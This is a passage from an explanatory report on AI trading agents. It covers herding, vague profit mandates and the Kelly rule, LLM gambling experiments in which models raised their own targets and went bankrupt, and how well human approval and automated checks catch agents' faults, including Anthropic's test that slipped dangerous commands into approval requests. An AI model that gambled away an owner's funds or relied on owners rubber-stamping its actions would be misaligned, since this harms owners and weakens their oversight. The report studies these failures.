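The third is that every agent used the same Qwen model and therefore had the same biases. Using several models may not fix this. In a separate test, DX Research Group kept the market data the same and swapped the tokens' names. The models chose tokens named after animals more often than others, and Claude, GPT, Grok and Qwen models had similar biases. Their explanations still cited market data.

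Finally, the agents may have crowded into FEET the way human speculators crowd into memecoins. Each purchase raised the volume and price momentum that the next agent saw, which made the token look more attractive. No change to the software would fully prevent this. With only twelve tokens available, some crowding was also likely by chance.

### Agents on both sides of the trade

The agents didn't always trade in the same direction. Barton and colleagues divided the contest into five-minute windows and found that 92.9 percent of trades took place in windows when agents were both buying and selling the same token. One model could produce both purchases and sales because customers had different strategies, settings and existing holdings. This is evidence against complete uniformity, but the test is weak because a window with 400 purchases and a single sale counts as two-sided.

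Other signs of herding are also hard to interpret. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten accounts sold the same token within ten minutes. But the fleet averaged about eight trades per token every ten minutes, so ten sales was not a very high threshold.

The accounts' holdings became more alike during the contest. The average overlap between pairs of accounts rose from 0.30 to 0.47, where overlap is the number of tokens both accounts hold divided by the number that at least one of them holds. For example, if one account holds FEET, DOGPANTS and POOPCOIN and another holds only the first two, the overlap is two-thirds. Some of the increase may have come from the eliminations, which left fewer tokens to choose from.

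A better measure would compare the agents' behaviour with what independent traders would do. Researchers who study fund managers have one, named after Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny, which tests whether traders buy or sell the same share as each other more often than chance would explain. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that had applied it to live trading by AI agents.

The memecoin fleet is also an extreme case, because only agents could trade in its market. The same number of small accounts buying a large company's shares would barely move the price.

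### Do AI traders herd less than people?

Financial authorities worry about what would happen if agents became a large part of ordinary markets. In February 2025 Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve warned that generative AI could lead to herding and concentrated risk, according to Treasury & Risk (2025). In November 2026 he raised the issue again, pointing to traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data (EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026)). Economists at the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, fear that "vibe trading", in which small investors carry out an AI's strategy without examining it properly, will lead to correlated strategies (Paperjam).

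The best-known experiment suggests the opposite. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) repeated a laboratory study of finance professionals, this time using four language models as the traders, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3. Each trader could buy or sell an asset that would end up worth either 0 or 100, after seeing what earlier traders had done and receiving a private signal that was right 70 percent of the time. Hansen and Lee asked what the trader would do after a good signal and after a bad one. A trader who would make the same trade in both cases was ignoring the signal.

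Professionals ignored their signal in 19 percent of decisions and the models in 9 percent. When the models ignored their signal, they always traded against the crowd. In a second version, where following other traders could sometimes be profitable, professionals ignored their signal in 12 percent of decisions and the models never did.

The models' independence was partly a mistake. In one example from the second version, most earlier traders had bought and the price had reached 62. Claude 3.7 calculated that a bad signal made the asset worth 30, so it would have sold. It left out the earlier purchases, which were good evidence that other traders had received good signals. With those included, the asset was worth 83, so the right decision was to buy. The models followed the crowd in 47 percent of decisions when Hansen and Lee prompted them to decide optimally, and their average earnings rose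 from about 4 to 15. A more capable model, or one told to maximise profit, might therefore herd much more than these did.

The experiment also uses a narrower meaning of herding than the one that worries regulators. It gives each trader a separate signal and tests whether traders abandon their own information to follow others. Customers' agents often read the same headlines and price data, so they can all make the same trade even when each follows its own information. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes another experiment, Fin-Bias, in which models copied analysts' ratings that researchers had placed in their prompts. If thousands of agents receive the same rating, copying it would make them trade alike even if none of them pays attention to the others.

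### Identical models that disagree

Copies of the same model can make different decisions. The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes simulations of investors deciding whether to withdraw from a fund. If too many leave, the fund fails, so each investor's best choice depends on what the others do. When the fund was healthy, language models never withdrew. When it was in middling condition, identical models with identical instructions formed different beliefs about the others, and some withdrew while the rest stayed.

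Q-learning programs, an older kind of AI that learns by trial and error, did worse, with all of them withdrawing even from a healthy fund. During training, they had sometimes lost everything by staying in, while leaving always paid a small amount, so they learned to leave. This suggests that replacing language models with conventional learning programs could make a mass withdrawal more likely.

The language models' disagreement also makes their behaviour harder to predict, and it disappeared easily. When the researchers gave each model a slightly different private estimate of the fund's health, the models' beliefs became more alike and they tended to take the same action.

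Simulated markets have given conflicting results. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models kept prices close to the asset's value and seldom produced the booms and crashes common among human traders. But their final portfolio values varied less than people's, which suggests that they used more similar strategies. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that agents reproduced patterns of human investor behaviour, with measurable effects on market stability. Differences in instructions could explain some of the conflict. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) found that agents stuck to their assigned strategies even at a loss, and that whether a bubble formed depended on the mix of strategies in the market.

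Crowding does the most damage in a crisis, but *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents herd more under stress. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on simulations that may help answer this. Their project compares language models with rule-based programs as portfolio managers to find which conditions make their decisions more or less alike (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026).

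Breeden (2026), a senior Bank of England official, said in the speech *Agents of change* that professional trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Breeden warned that this could change quickly and that agents responding in the same way to the same trigger could make a volatile market worse.

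## Vague objectives: what "maximise returns" leaves undecided

An owner who tells a trading agent to "maximise returns" sets no limit on risk or anything else. The agent has to decide how much risk to take, and it can take far more or far less than the owner wanted while following the instruction exactly, which makes this a different problem from strategy drift.

### What the instruction leaves out

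An owner who asks only for maximum returns hasn't said when they will need the money. Wang notes that US shares lost a third of their value in 23 trading days in early 2020. They reached a new high by August. An owner who had to sell at the low point to pay a house deposit would have lost a third of the money, a loss they would have avoided if they could have waited until August.

The owner also hasn't said how large a loss they could bear, whether the agent may borrow, which assets it may trade or when it should stop. Any of these can decide the result. In one of Wang's tests, the agent could sell short in some accounts, which means selling borrowed shares to profit if their price falls. Compared with allowing only ordinary purchases, this raised returns by 9.0 percentage points in the falling market of 2022. In 2020 it lowered them by 14.4 points, because the agents opened their short positions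 after the crash and prices then rebounded.

Even the word "returns" is unclear, because it could mean returns before or after costs. An agent that earns 5 percent on $10,000 in a year and costs $600 to run makes $500 before costs but loses $100 after them.

An owner might have any of several objectives from investment theory in mind. *Constructing a Portfolio Optimization Benchmark Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Cho and Kim, 2026) has test questions for five of them: the highest return, the lowest volatility, the smallest drawdown, the smallest average loss in the worst cases, and the highest Sharpe ratio, which is the return above that of cash divided by volatility. The best portfolio for one objective can be a poor choice for another. Suppose cash earns 2 percent a year, a share fund has an expected return of 9 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percent, and a bond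 fund has an expected return of 4 percent and a standard deviation of 5 percent. If the two funds move independently and the owner puts all the money into them, the highest expected return requires 100 percent in shares, the highest Sharpe ratio about 18 percent, and the lowest volatility about 6 percent. "Get me the best return you can" could plausibly mean the highest expected return or the highest Sharpe ratio, and the portfolio with the highest expected return is nearly four times as volatile as the one with the highest Sharpe ratio.

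### Why the literal reading can ruin the owner

Suppose an agent can bet repeatedly at even money on a coin that it calls correctly 55 percent of the time. It gains the amount staked when it wins and loses that amount when it doesn't, so each dollar staked becomes $1.10 on average. Staking more always raises the owner's expected wealth. An agent that maximises expected wealth therefore has to stake the whole account every time.

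After ten rounds, an account that began with $10,000 is worth $25,900 on average. That average comes entirely from the 0.25 percent chance (0.55^10) of winning all ten bets, which would leave the owner with $10.24 million. In the other 99.75 percent of cases the owner has nothing. *The Kelly Criterion And Utility Function Optimisation For Stochastic Binary Games* (2025) gives the chance of ruin within N rounds as 1 − p^N, where p is the chance of winning each bet. Ruin therefore approaches certainty as the game goes on. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) explains that maximising expected wealth calls for the largest permitted bet, however small the coin's advantage.

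In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed maximising the long-run rate of growth instead. If the agent stakes a fraction f of the account each round, a win multiplies the account by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. The average growth rate per round is therefore:

growth = p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

If p is the chance of winning and f is the fraction of the account staked, a slightly larger stake stops helping when p ÷ (1 + f) equals (1 − p) ÷ (1 − f), which happens at f = 2p − 1. For a coin that wins 55 percent of the time, this is a stake of 10 percent of the account. The stake shrinks after every loss, so a run of losses can make the account very small but never empty it.

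The table shows what happens to $10,000 over 100 rounds. The median is the result that half of all players would match or beat.

| Staked each round | Average result | Median result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $16,500 | $14,600 |
| 10% | $27,000 | $16,500 |
| 20% | $72,400 | $9,900 |
| 40% | $505,000 | $113 |
| 100% | $138 million | $0 |

The average keeps rising with the stake, but the median is highest at 10 percent. At 20 percent the typical player ends slightly poorer than they started, even though the coin favours them. *Why Markets are Inefficient* (2018) describes a critical fraction above which betting leads to eventual ruin. For this coin, that fraction is just under 20 percent.

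### Why an owner may want less risk than Kelly's rule

Kelly's rule produces the fastest long-run growth, but the account can fall sharply along the way. An owner who stakes 10 percent each round and keeps playing has nearly an even chance of seeing the account fall to half its starting value at some point. Staking 5 percent cuts that chance to about 12 percent and keeps three-quarters of the growth rate. This is why many gamblers and investors stake only a fraction of what Kelly's rule recommends.

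The rule suits people with more tolerance for risk than most of us have, according to *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2017). *Hedging in Sequential Experiments* (2024) recounts Kelly's own remark that if the game ends after a set number of rounds, the best strategy depends on the gambler's preference "of being broke or possessing a fortune." The owner has to state that preference, because no formula can supply it.

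Kelly's rule also requires an accurate estimate of the odds. If an agent estimates its chance of winning at 55 percent but the true chance is 52.5 percent, it will stake 10 percent when it should stake 5 percent, and the larger stake produces no long-run growth. If the true chance is 50 percent, it should stake nothing. The agents in Wang's test had no measurable edge in choosing shares, so an agent in their position that maximised growth might still hold the whole market, but it wouldn't bet on one company over another.

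A model that can write out the Kelly rule may still not follow it. In *KellyBench* (2026), language models managed a betting fund through the 2023–24 season of English Premier League football. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never lost the whole fund in any of their five attempts. In nine of 25 attempts examined for mistakes, the model used no principled method to size its bets. In seven, it wrote code for the Kelly rule but never ran it when betting.

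### Which instructions made models gamble?

A common warning about vague objectives is that an agent told to maximise profit will gamble the account away. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) reports directly relevant experiments on six older or smaller models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, in simulated games in which players lose money on average.

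In the investment game, each model began with $100. Every round, it could leave with its money or choose one of three gambles. In the version for the two open models, the safest gamble paid 1.8 times the stake half the time, the middle one paid 3.6 times a quarter of the time, and the riskiest paid 9 times a tenth of the time. All three lost an average of 10 cents per dollar staked, so leaving at once maximised expected wealth.

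Lee and colleagues compared four prompts: no objective, an instruction to maximise reward, an instruction to set a target and follow it, and both instructions together. Models went bankrupt in about 19 percent of games when given either no objective or only the instruction to maximise reward. The bankruptcy rate rose to about 36 percent when they were told to set their own target, with or without the instruction to maximise reward.

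The increase varied widely between models. GPT-4o-mini's bankruptcy rate rose from 16 to 50 percent and GPT-4.1-mini's from 6 to 33 percent, but Gemma 2 9B's stayed at about 11 percent.

Targets often failed to make the models stop, because the models raised them. This happened in 25 to 37 percent of the games where they were asked for a target, counting only targets they stated outright. In one game, GPT-4o-mini doubled its money to $200 and then set a target of at least $500. A target could also keep a losing model betting, even though every bet lost money on average. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was down to $66, it wrote, "With $66 currently, I need to gain $34 or more."

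Models asked to set their own target went bankrupt about twice as often as models given no objective, even though the prompt with no objective was the vaguest of the four. Vagueness alone therefore can't explain the result. The harm came from letting the model choose its own target.

In a second game, however, a simulated slot machine, models that could choose their own stakes went bankrupt more often when the prompt told them to maximise their reward. In the two open models that Lee and colleagues analysed most closely, this effect was nearly as large as that of a self-set target. The investment game alone therefore doesn't refute the popular warning, though the warning is too simple.

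### The freedom to bet again after a loss

The slot machine paid triple the stake on 30 percent of bets, so the average loss was again 10 cents per dollar. All six models went bankrupt more often when they could choose their stakes than when every bet was $10. Having a choice may not have been the cause, because it also let the models bet much more than $10. Lee and colleagues therefore ran another test on Llama 3.1 8B, adding one freedom at a time.

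| Betting rule | Average bet | Average rounds | Bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every bet is $70 | $68 | 1.0 | 2% |
| Model picks one stake, up to $70, and keeps it | $37 | 1.9 | 5% |
| Model picks a new stake each round, up to $70 | $31 | 15.9 | 85% |
| Model picks a new stake each round, up to $100 | $31 | 15.1 | 80% |

The model went bankrupt much more often when it could change its stake after seeing the last result. Its average bet was smaller, but it played more rounds. Multiplying the average bet by the number of rounds gives a total staked of about $490 a game, up from about $68, so the expected loss rose from roughly $7 to $49. In this respect the result is closer to overtrading than to a single reckless bet.

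Part of the gap arose because Llama played so little when every bet was $70. It declined to play at all in 39 percent of games and usually stopped after its first loss. The effect was also much smaller in Gemma, whose bankruptcy rate rose from 1 to 15 percent when it could revise its stake. But three commercial models showed the effect as well as the open ones. With the same maximum bet under both rules, letting the commercial models choose their stake raised their bankruptcy rates by an average of 7 to 45 percentage points, depending on the maximum.

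Stating plainly what the objective required reduced bankruptcies considerably. When the prompt explained that the game lost money on average and that stopping at once would maximise expected value, Llama's bankruptcy rate with free stakes fell from 82 to 47 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 32 to 2 percent. Giving the odds and the payout, from which a model could have worked this out, had a smaller effect. Among prompts of similar complexity, bankruptcy rates were 5 to 8 percentage points lower when the prompt included them.

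These experiments suggest that the risk for the owner of a trading agent lies less in the word "maximise" than in the decisions left to the agent. An agent that can set its own target, resize its bets after a loss and continue until its money runs out has the same freedoms that caused the damage in these experiments. It is unclear how far the result applies to markets. Quitting was always the right choice in these games, whereas leaving the stock market has often been a mistake. The models were also weak by current standards, and a stronger one may recognise a losing game without help.

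### Agents that took less risk than they could

Wang's results suggest that a vague objective does not reliably make agents reckless. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite margin accounts and told them in the prompt that they could hold positions worth up to twice their own money. None of them borrowed. The highest exposure in any run was 125 percent of the account, which resulted from price movements between decisions, and the average in the margin accounts was 47 percent.

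This caution may have come partly from the harness. Wang's standard prompt gave no trading style, but it labelled the state of the market with terms such as "uncertain" or "risk-off", which could have encouraged the models to hold cash. In Alpha Arena, by contrast, several models told to maximise profit lost heavily on leveraged bets. A similar objective can evidently lead to very different amounts of risk, depending on the model, market and prompt.

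Taking too little risk also reduced returns. During the 2026 period in Wang's main test, a fund tracking the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, gained 12.1 percent. When names and dates were hidden, no model averaged more than 8.1 percent, largely because the agents kept so much in cash.

When the owner doesn't state a tolerance for risk, the model's own tendencies may determine how much risk it takes. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, compared six models with 100 people in three tasks: steering a drone, prioritising patients and allocating investments. Each model and person first rated how dangerous the situation was and then chose an action. Comparing the actions of those who gave the same rating separates willingness to take a risk from failure to notice it.

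Five of the six models kept almost the same ranking, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. The models' attitudes to risk also covered a narrower range than people's. An owner who doesn't state their risk tolerance may get the model's instead, and that may change if they switch models. However, the tasks involved separate decisions in invented situations, so they don't show how much risk each model would take over months in a real account.

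### What one sentence about cash changed

Agents respond when the prompt specifies how much risk to take. Wang had GPT-5.6 Luna trade nine large stocks and index funds with and without various rules, over the same three market periods. One rule required it to keep at least 30 percent in cash whenever the market label was "uncertain" or "risk-off". That rule lowered the average proportion of the account held in stocks by 30.3 percentage points, with a drop in all six pairs of runs. It also reduced the largest drawdown by 9.4 points.

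The rule didn't help the agent pick better stocks. It also had no measurable effect on total returns, partly because six pairs of runs are only enough to detect a large effect. In an earlier pilot with three models, returns were 7.3 points higher with a set of four risk rules that included this one. When Wang repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Luna alone, returns with the four rules were 7.5 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

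An even simpler rule is to keep a fixed share of the account in cash at all times. With 30 percent in cash, the agent did 11.9 points better than without the rule in the falling market of 2022, but 21.4 points worse in 2020, when prices crashed and recovered. An owner who sets such a rule is choosing how much to expose the account to both falls and recoveries.

Here too the agent went further than the rule required. The 30 percent rule lowered the share in stocks by an average of 36.7 percentage points. The agent must therefore have held an average of at least 36.7 percent in cash under the rule, even if it would otherwise have been fully invested.

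### Do owners who give concrete instructions do better?

Some evidence comes from the memecoin fleet, whose customers had their own money at stake. Barton and colleagues reported in April 2026 that customers whose instructions named exit conditions or changed specific settings finished in profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. Among 87 owners who set the sliders and typed strategies but never used the chat, 41 percent made a profit, the highest rate of any active group.

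In their September paper, Barton and colleagues repeat the 4.2 figure but describe it as a comparison with the median owner. This is hard to reconcile with their other numbers. Only 16.2 percent of all accounts made a profit, and 4.2 times that would be 68 percent, far above the 41 percent they call the highest. The April comparison, with owners who made vague requests, is more plausible.

Whichever comparison is right, the figure doesn't prove that concrete instructions caused the profits. Customers weren't randomly assigned a type of instruction, and those who specified an exit may know more about trading, check their accounts more often or start with a better strategy. Barton and colleagues call the result observational for this reason.

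The content of the instructions may also matter more than their precision. Most accounts lost money, so an instruction to sell under certain conditions could have helped just by getting the owner out of memecoins early. An equally precise instruction to buy whenever prices fell and never sell might have done very badly. The measure is also crude, because a one-dollar gain counts as a success and a small loss counts the same as a near-total one.

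A better test would take owners who gave vague instructions, help a random half write concrete ones, and compare the two groups' profits and losses. Until someone runs that test, the best-supported benefit of a concrete instruction is that the owner can tell whether the agent followed it.

### When a precise instruction goes wrong

Agents can also misread numerical instructions. The memecoin agents that treated "up to 33%" as a target turned a limit on each holding into a plan for the whole portfolio. The limit permits an account with 5 percent in each of two coins and 90 percent in cash. An agent that reads it as a target and picks three coins will put 33 percent of the account into each, leaving almost no cash and taking more risk because of a rule meant to reduce it.

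The mistake is understandable because "up to 33%" gives the agent a maximum but no target, and 33 is the only number available. A mandate could instead include a target, a maximum and a range in which the agent should not trade, such as "aim for 10 percent in each coin, never exceed 33 percent, and leave the holding alone if it is between 5 and 15 percent".

One instruction can also keep another from taking effect. In one version of the memecoin prompt, the developers placed general advice about the pace of trading before the owner's high-priority strategies, which were supposed to override it. The general advice still accounted for 68.6 percent of decisions not to trade, according to Barton and colleagues. Putting the exceptions first fixed the problem. An owner who wrote a clear strategy could not have known that its position in the prompt was the cause.

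An agent can also faithfully carry out a precise instruction that is unwise. The slider for trade size was the most reliable control in the memecoin fleet. At its lowest setting, agents spent about 2 percent of their available money on a purchase, and at its highest, about 95 percent. In the futures fleet, owners who asked for too much leverage usually got it.

### Turning a vague mandate into terms that someone can check

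Barton and colleagues consider a mandate faulty if it asks the software to "outperform" without naming permitted assets, an exit rule or a limit on risk. In their view, the software should catch this fault before trading starts. It could ask the owner for the missing terms. It could also point out contradictions, such as an instruction to hold forever combined with a slider set to short holding periods.

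One research system already does some of this translation. In Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPM*, an agent manages a simulated $1 million in large US companies, and each of three familiar words has a fixed meaning:

| Word in the mandate | Most in one company | Most companies | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 5% | 30 | 10% |
| Balanced | 10% | 20 | No figure given |
| Aggressive | 25% | 10 | No figure given |

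If the owner types something else, such as "a cautious retiree", a language model translates it into the same kinds of limits and rates its confidence in the translation. When confidence is low or the request contradicts itself, the system flags the mandate and uses the balanced limits.

These terms are easy to check, but they may not be what the owner meant. The conservative portfolio can have 90 percent of its money in shares. If those shares fell by a third, as the US market did in early 2020, the account would lose 30 percent, which few cautious retirees would call conservative. When the system can't determine what the owner wants, defaulting to "balanced" is also a guess, and asking the owner would be safer.

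Spelling out terms also matters ethically. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that people asked for more cheating when they could give a machine a general goal instead of precise instructions. The experiments weren't about trading, but an owner who asks only for profit can similarly avoid asking how the agent makes it.

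Suppose an owner has $20,000, will need $15,000 of it for a house deposit in three years, and has typed "maximise my returns". A checkable version might look like this:

| Question | The owner's terms |
|---|---|
| When do I need the money? | $15,000 on 1 December 2029. |
| What may the agent hold? | Two funds, which I name: a broad share index fund and a fund of short-term government debt. |
| How much risk may it take? | Between 25 and 35 percent in the share fund, based on the previous day's closing prices. |
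| May it borrow or sell short? | No. |
| When should it trade? | On the first trading day of each month, and only if the share fund is outside its range. Trade back to the nearer end of the range. |
| How much may it spend? | $20 a year, including spreads, data and the cost of running the model. |
| When should it stop? | If the account closes below $16,500, place no more orders and message me. Otherwise, sell the share fund on 1 December 2028. |
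| What if something is unclear? | Place no order and ask me. |

These numbers are consistent with each other. With 35 percent in shares, a sudden halving of share prices would cost $3,500 and leave $16,500, which still covers the deposit and is the level at which the agent has to stop. Twelve decisions a year would cost about $6 even with Claude Fable 5, which cost 49 cents per decision in DX Research Group's test. Moving $500 between the funds would cost about $1 at a spread cost of 10 basis points per side.

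A person with the account's records could check each of these terms, but no record could show whether an agent had "maximised" returns. If the terms are written only in a prompt, they are still requests that the model may misread. They can also cost the owner money, which the original instruction did not make clear. With 30 percent in shares, $14,000 of the account is in government debt, so in a year when shares rise by 12 percent the owner misses about $1,700 of gains, less the interest earned on the debt.

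## Human review: what it catches, and whether delegation weakens it

A person can review a trading agent in three ways. With approval before each trade, the agent proposes an order and waits for the owner to accept or reject it. With monitoring, the owner watches the account's positions and steps in if something looks wrong. With periodic review, the owner goes through the account's records, perhaps once a month, and decides whether to keep trusting the strategy.

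| | Overtrading | Strategy drift | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each trade | Easy to miss, because each order costs little | Reveals a forbidden purchase, but not a failure to sell | Visible only if the request shows the whole portfolio |
| Monitoring of positions | Invisible if the agent keeps returning to the same holdings | Reveals holdings that are off target, but not unauthorised conduct | Reveals large positions and high leverage |
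| Periodic review | Reveals turnover and total cost | Reveals both, if the reviewer compares trades and holdings with the mandate | Reveals it, but perhaps after a liquidation |

Overtrading is hardest to see when an owner reviews orders one at a time. Gemini's turnover in the Chinese share test was 51. At that rate, an agent with a $10,000 account might swap $1,000 of one share for another 510 times a year. At 10 basis points per side, each swap costs $2, and few owners would reject an order because of a $2 cost. They would see the $1,020 total only in a record of the whole year.

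An order to put 5 percent of the account into a chip company looks harmless unless the approval request also shows that the account already holds shares in nine others.

Owners can also do some of the oversight before the agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers who supervise AI agents that write software. Besides watching the agents and checking the results, the developers set restrictions in advance and planned tasks with them. The equivalent for a trading agent is a mandate whose terms a reviewer can later check.

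### How long review takes, and how long faults last

The memecoin agents made a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day. An owner who spent thirty seconds reviewing each one would need 2.4 hours a day. Reviewing only the orders would take about 24 minutes, since at the highest activity setting the agents traded on 16.8 percent of calls, or about 48 times a day. But the orders would arrive about every half hour, day and night. An owner who slept for eight hours would wake to about 16 requests, most of them based on prices that had since changed.

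Checking less often saves time but lets faults run longer. If a fault is equally likely to begin at any time, a review that always catches it will do so, on average, after half the interval between reviews. That is about 15 days for a monthly review and 3.5 days for a weekly one. If each review has only a probability q of catching the fault, the wait is longer:

average delay = interval × (1 ÷ q − ½)

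A weekly check that catches the fault half the time takes 10.5 days on average to find it, less than a thorough monthly review. A weekly glance that catches it one time in ten takes 66 days. To find the fault sooner than the monthly review does, a weekly check has to catch it at least 38 percent of the time. Real delays could be longer, because the formula assumes each check is independent, and a reviewer who has missed a fault once may well miss it again.

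The cost of a delay in catching a fault depends on the fault. Overtrading that costs 10 percent a year takes about $41 from a $10,000 account in 15 days. At 5x leverage in a volatile asset, the owner can lose all the money behind a position overnight. Monthly review is therefore reasonable for catching overtrading but too slow for excessive leverage.

### Do people use the review they have?

Robinhood's customers can see every trade their agents make, but they may not look at them. In the terms published with its launch statement, Robinhood makes customers responsible for reviewing account activity and monitoring positions. It also warns them that agents' strategies may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time.

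The best evidence on whether people use such powers comes from programming, where AI agents have been common for longer. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a survey of software practitioners, 40.2 percent said they let agents run with little active monitoring, and 31.8 percent said they paid less attention once an agent had worked reliably several times.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate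 fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

An automated check, in which a separate program judges each command, blocked 89.0 percent of the same commands. Only six testers rejected a command that the automated check had allowed, so adding human review would have raised the proportion caught to 89.6 percent.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default in its own product. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often the check blocks harmless ones. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, and people may read more carefully when their savings are involved. But a dangerous command is easier to recognise than a bad trade, because an order to buy $2,000 of a chip company looks much the same whether the reasons for it are good or invented.

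People seem to review plans more critically than individual actions. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of single commands. A plan gives people more to disagree with, so the gap doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully. But it suggests that an owner may do better to review the trading strategy than a stream of orders.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users do, but also interrupt the agent more often. They appear to supervise by monitoring the agent instead of approving each action. Monitoring a trading agent's positions would show the user the whole portfolio, but the user could catch a bad order only after it had gone through.

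### Checking a machine that is usually right

Automation complacency means checking a machine's work less because it is usually right, and automation bias means deferring to the machine even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists studied both, mostly in aviation, long before language models existed.

Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep an aircraft on target while watching gauges and a map, and had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned these students that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

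The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of them.

The students guessed that the aid was right about 82 percent of the time, when it was actually right 94 percent of the time, so excessive faith in it doesn't explain this. They knew it could be wrong and had a perfect source of information in front of them, but they were also busy with the joystick. The owner of a trading agent is usually busy with another task too.

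Despite these errors, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. The aid reduced the total number of mistakes but made people much worse at catching the machine's own. This supports the claim that delegation weakens review, but also shows why that may be worth accepting, depending on how serious the remaining mistakes are. In a simulator every missed event counts the same, but in trading a few mistakes can cause most of the losses, as the liquidations did in the futures fleet.

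Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found a similar problem among people supervising an AI agent. They asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks each with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. In a third of the tasks, the fault was silent, meaning the code passed the checks provided but broke a written requirement. The researchers had told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

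Participants found and fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 tasks. When they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of cases, so asking an owner whether the agent seems to be working properly may reveal very little. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the faults and beginners fixed 17 percent, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Obvious failures made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the silent fault. These numbers are small, and participants did no better overall after a visible failure than before one. If the pattern holds for trading, an owner who has just had a large loss will check the next order closely but stop doing so after a good one.

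Participants also took longer when they succeeded, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Checking a trade should take less time than checking a program, but thirty seconds may not be enough for either. Checking the memecoin agent's 48 daily orders at 10.8 minutes each would take more than eight and a half hours.

The approval screen can also make it easier for the owner to defer to the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort. So an app that lets the owner accept an order with one tap but asks for a reason to reject it would discourage rejections.

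### Reviewing financial advice

Financial advice often has no single right answer, a difficulty that the programming tests lack. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven investment products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Participants then saw an AI system's recommendation and could change their choice. Half were randomly assigned to see an aggressive portfolio and the others a conservative one. GPT models produced both portfolios from the same product information.

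After seeing the recommendation, 81 percent of people changed their portfolios, nearly always in its direction. Those who did moved about halfway toward it. Counting everyone, about 37 percent of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to the final portfolios. As a result, the people given the aggressive advice took more risk, with no detectable improvement in their returns relative to that risk.

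Human judgement therefore weakened the AI's influence considerably but did not remove it. The participants had already chosen their own portfolios and could compare the advice with them. Owners who see only an agent's proposed order have no such starting point, so they may filter out less when approving it. Explanations may not help much, since giving some participants a short rationale for the recommendation made no detectable difference to how closely they followed it.

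The experiment measures how far people follow advice, not whether they can tell good advice from bad. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) concludes that investors may not recognise good financial advice and are vulnerable to acting on bad advice from language models. An approval button lets such investors accept or reject a trade, but it does not give them the knowledge to choose well.

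### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Professionals can fail at review too. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, made millions of unintended trades in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 and lost more than $460 million. Its software followed fixed rules and did not use AI.

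Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. SMARS still contained code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg from sending more orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

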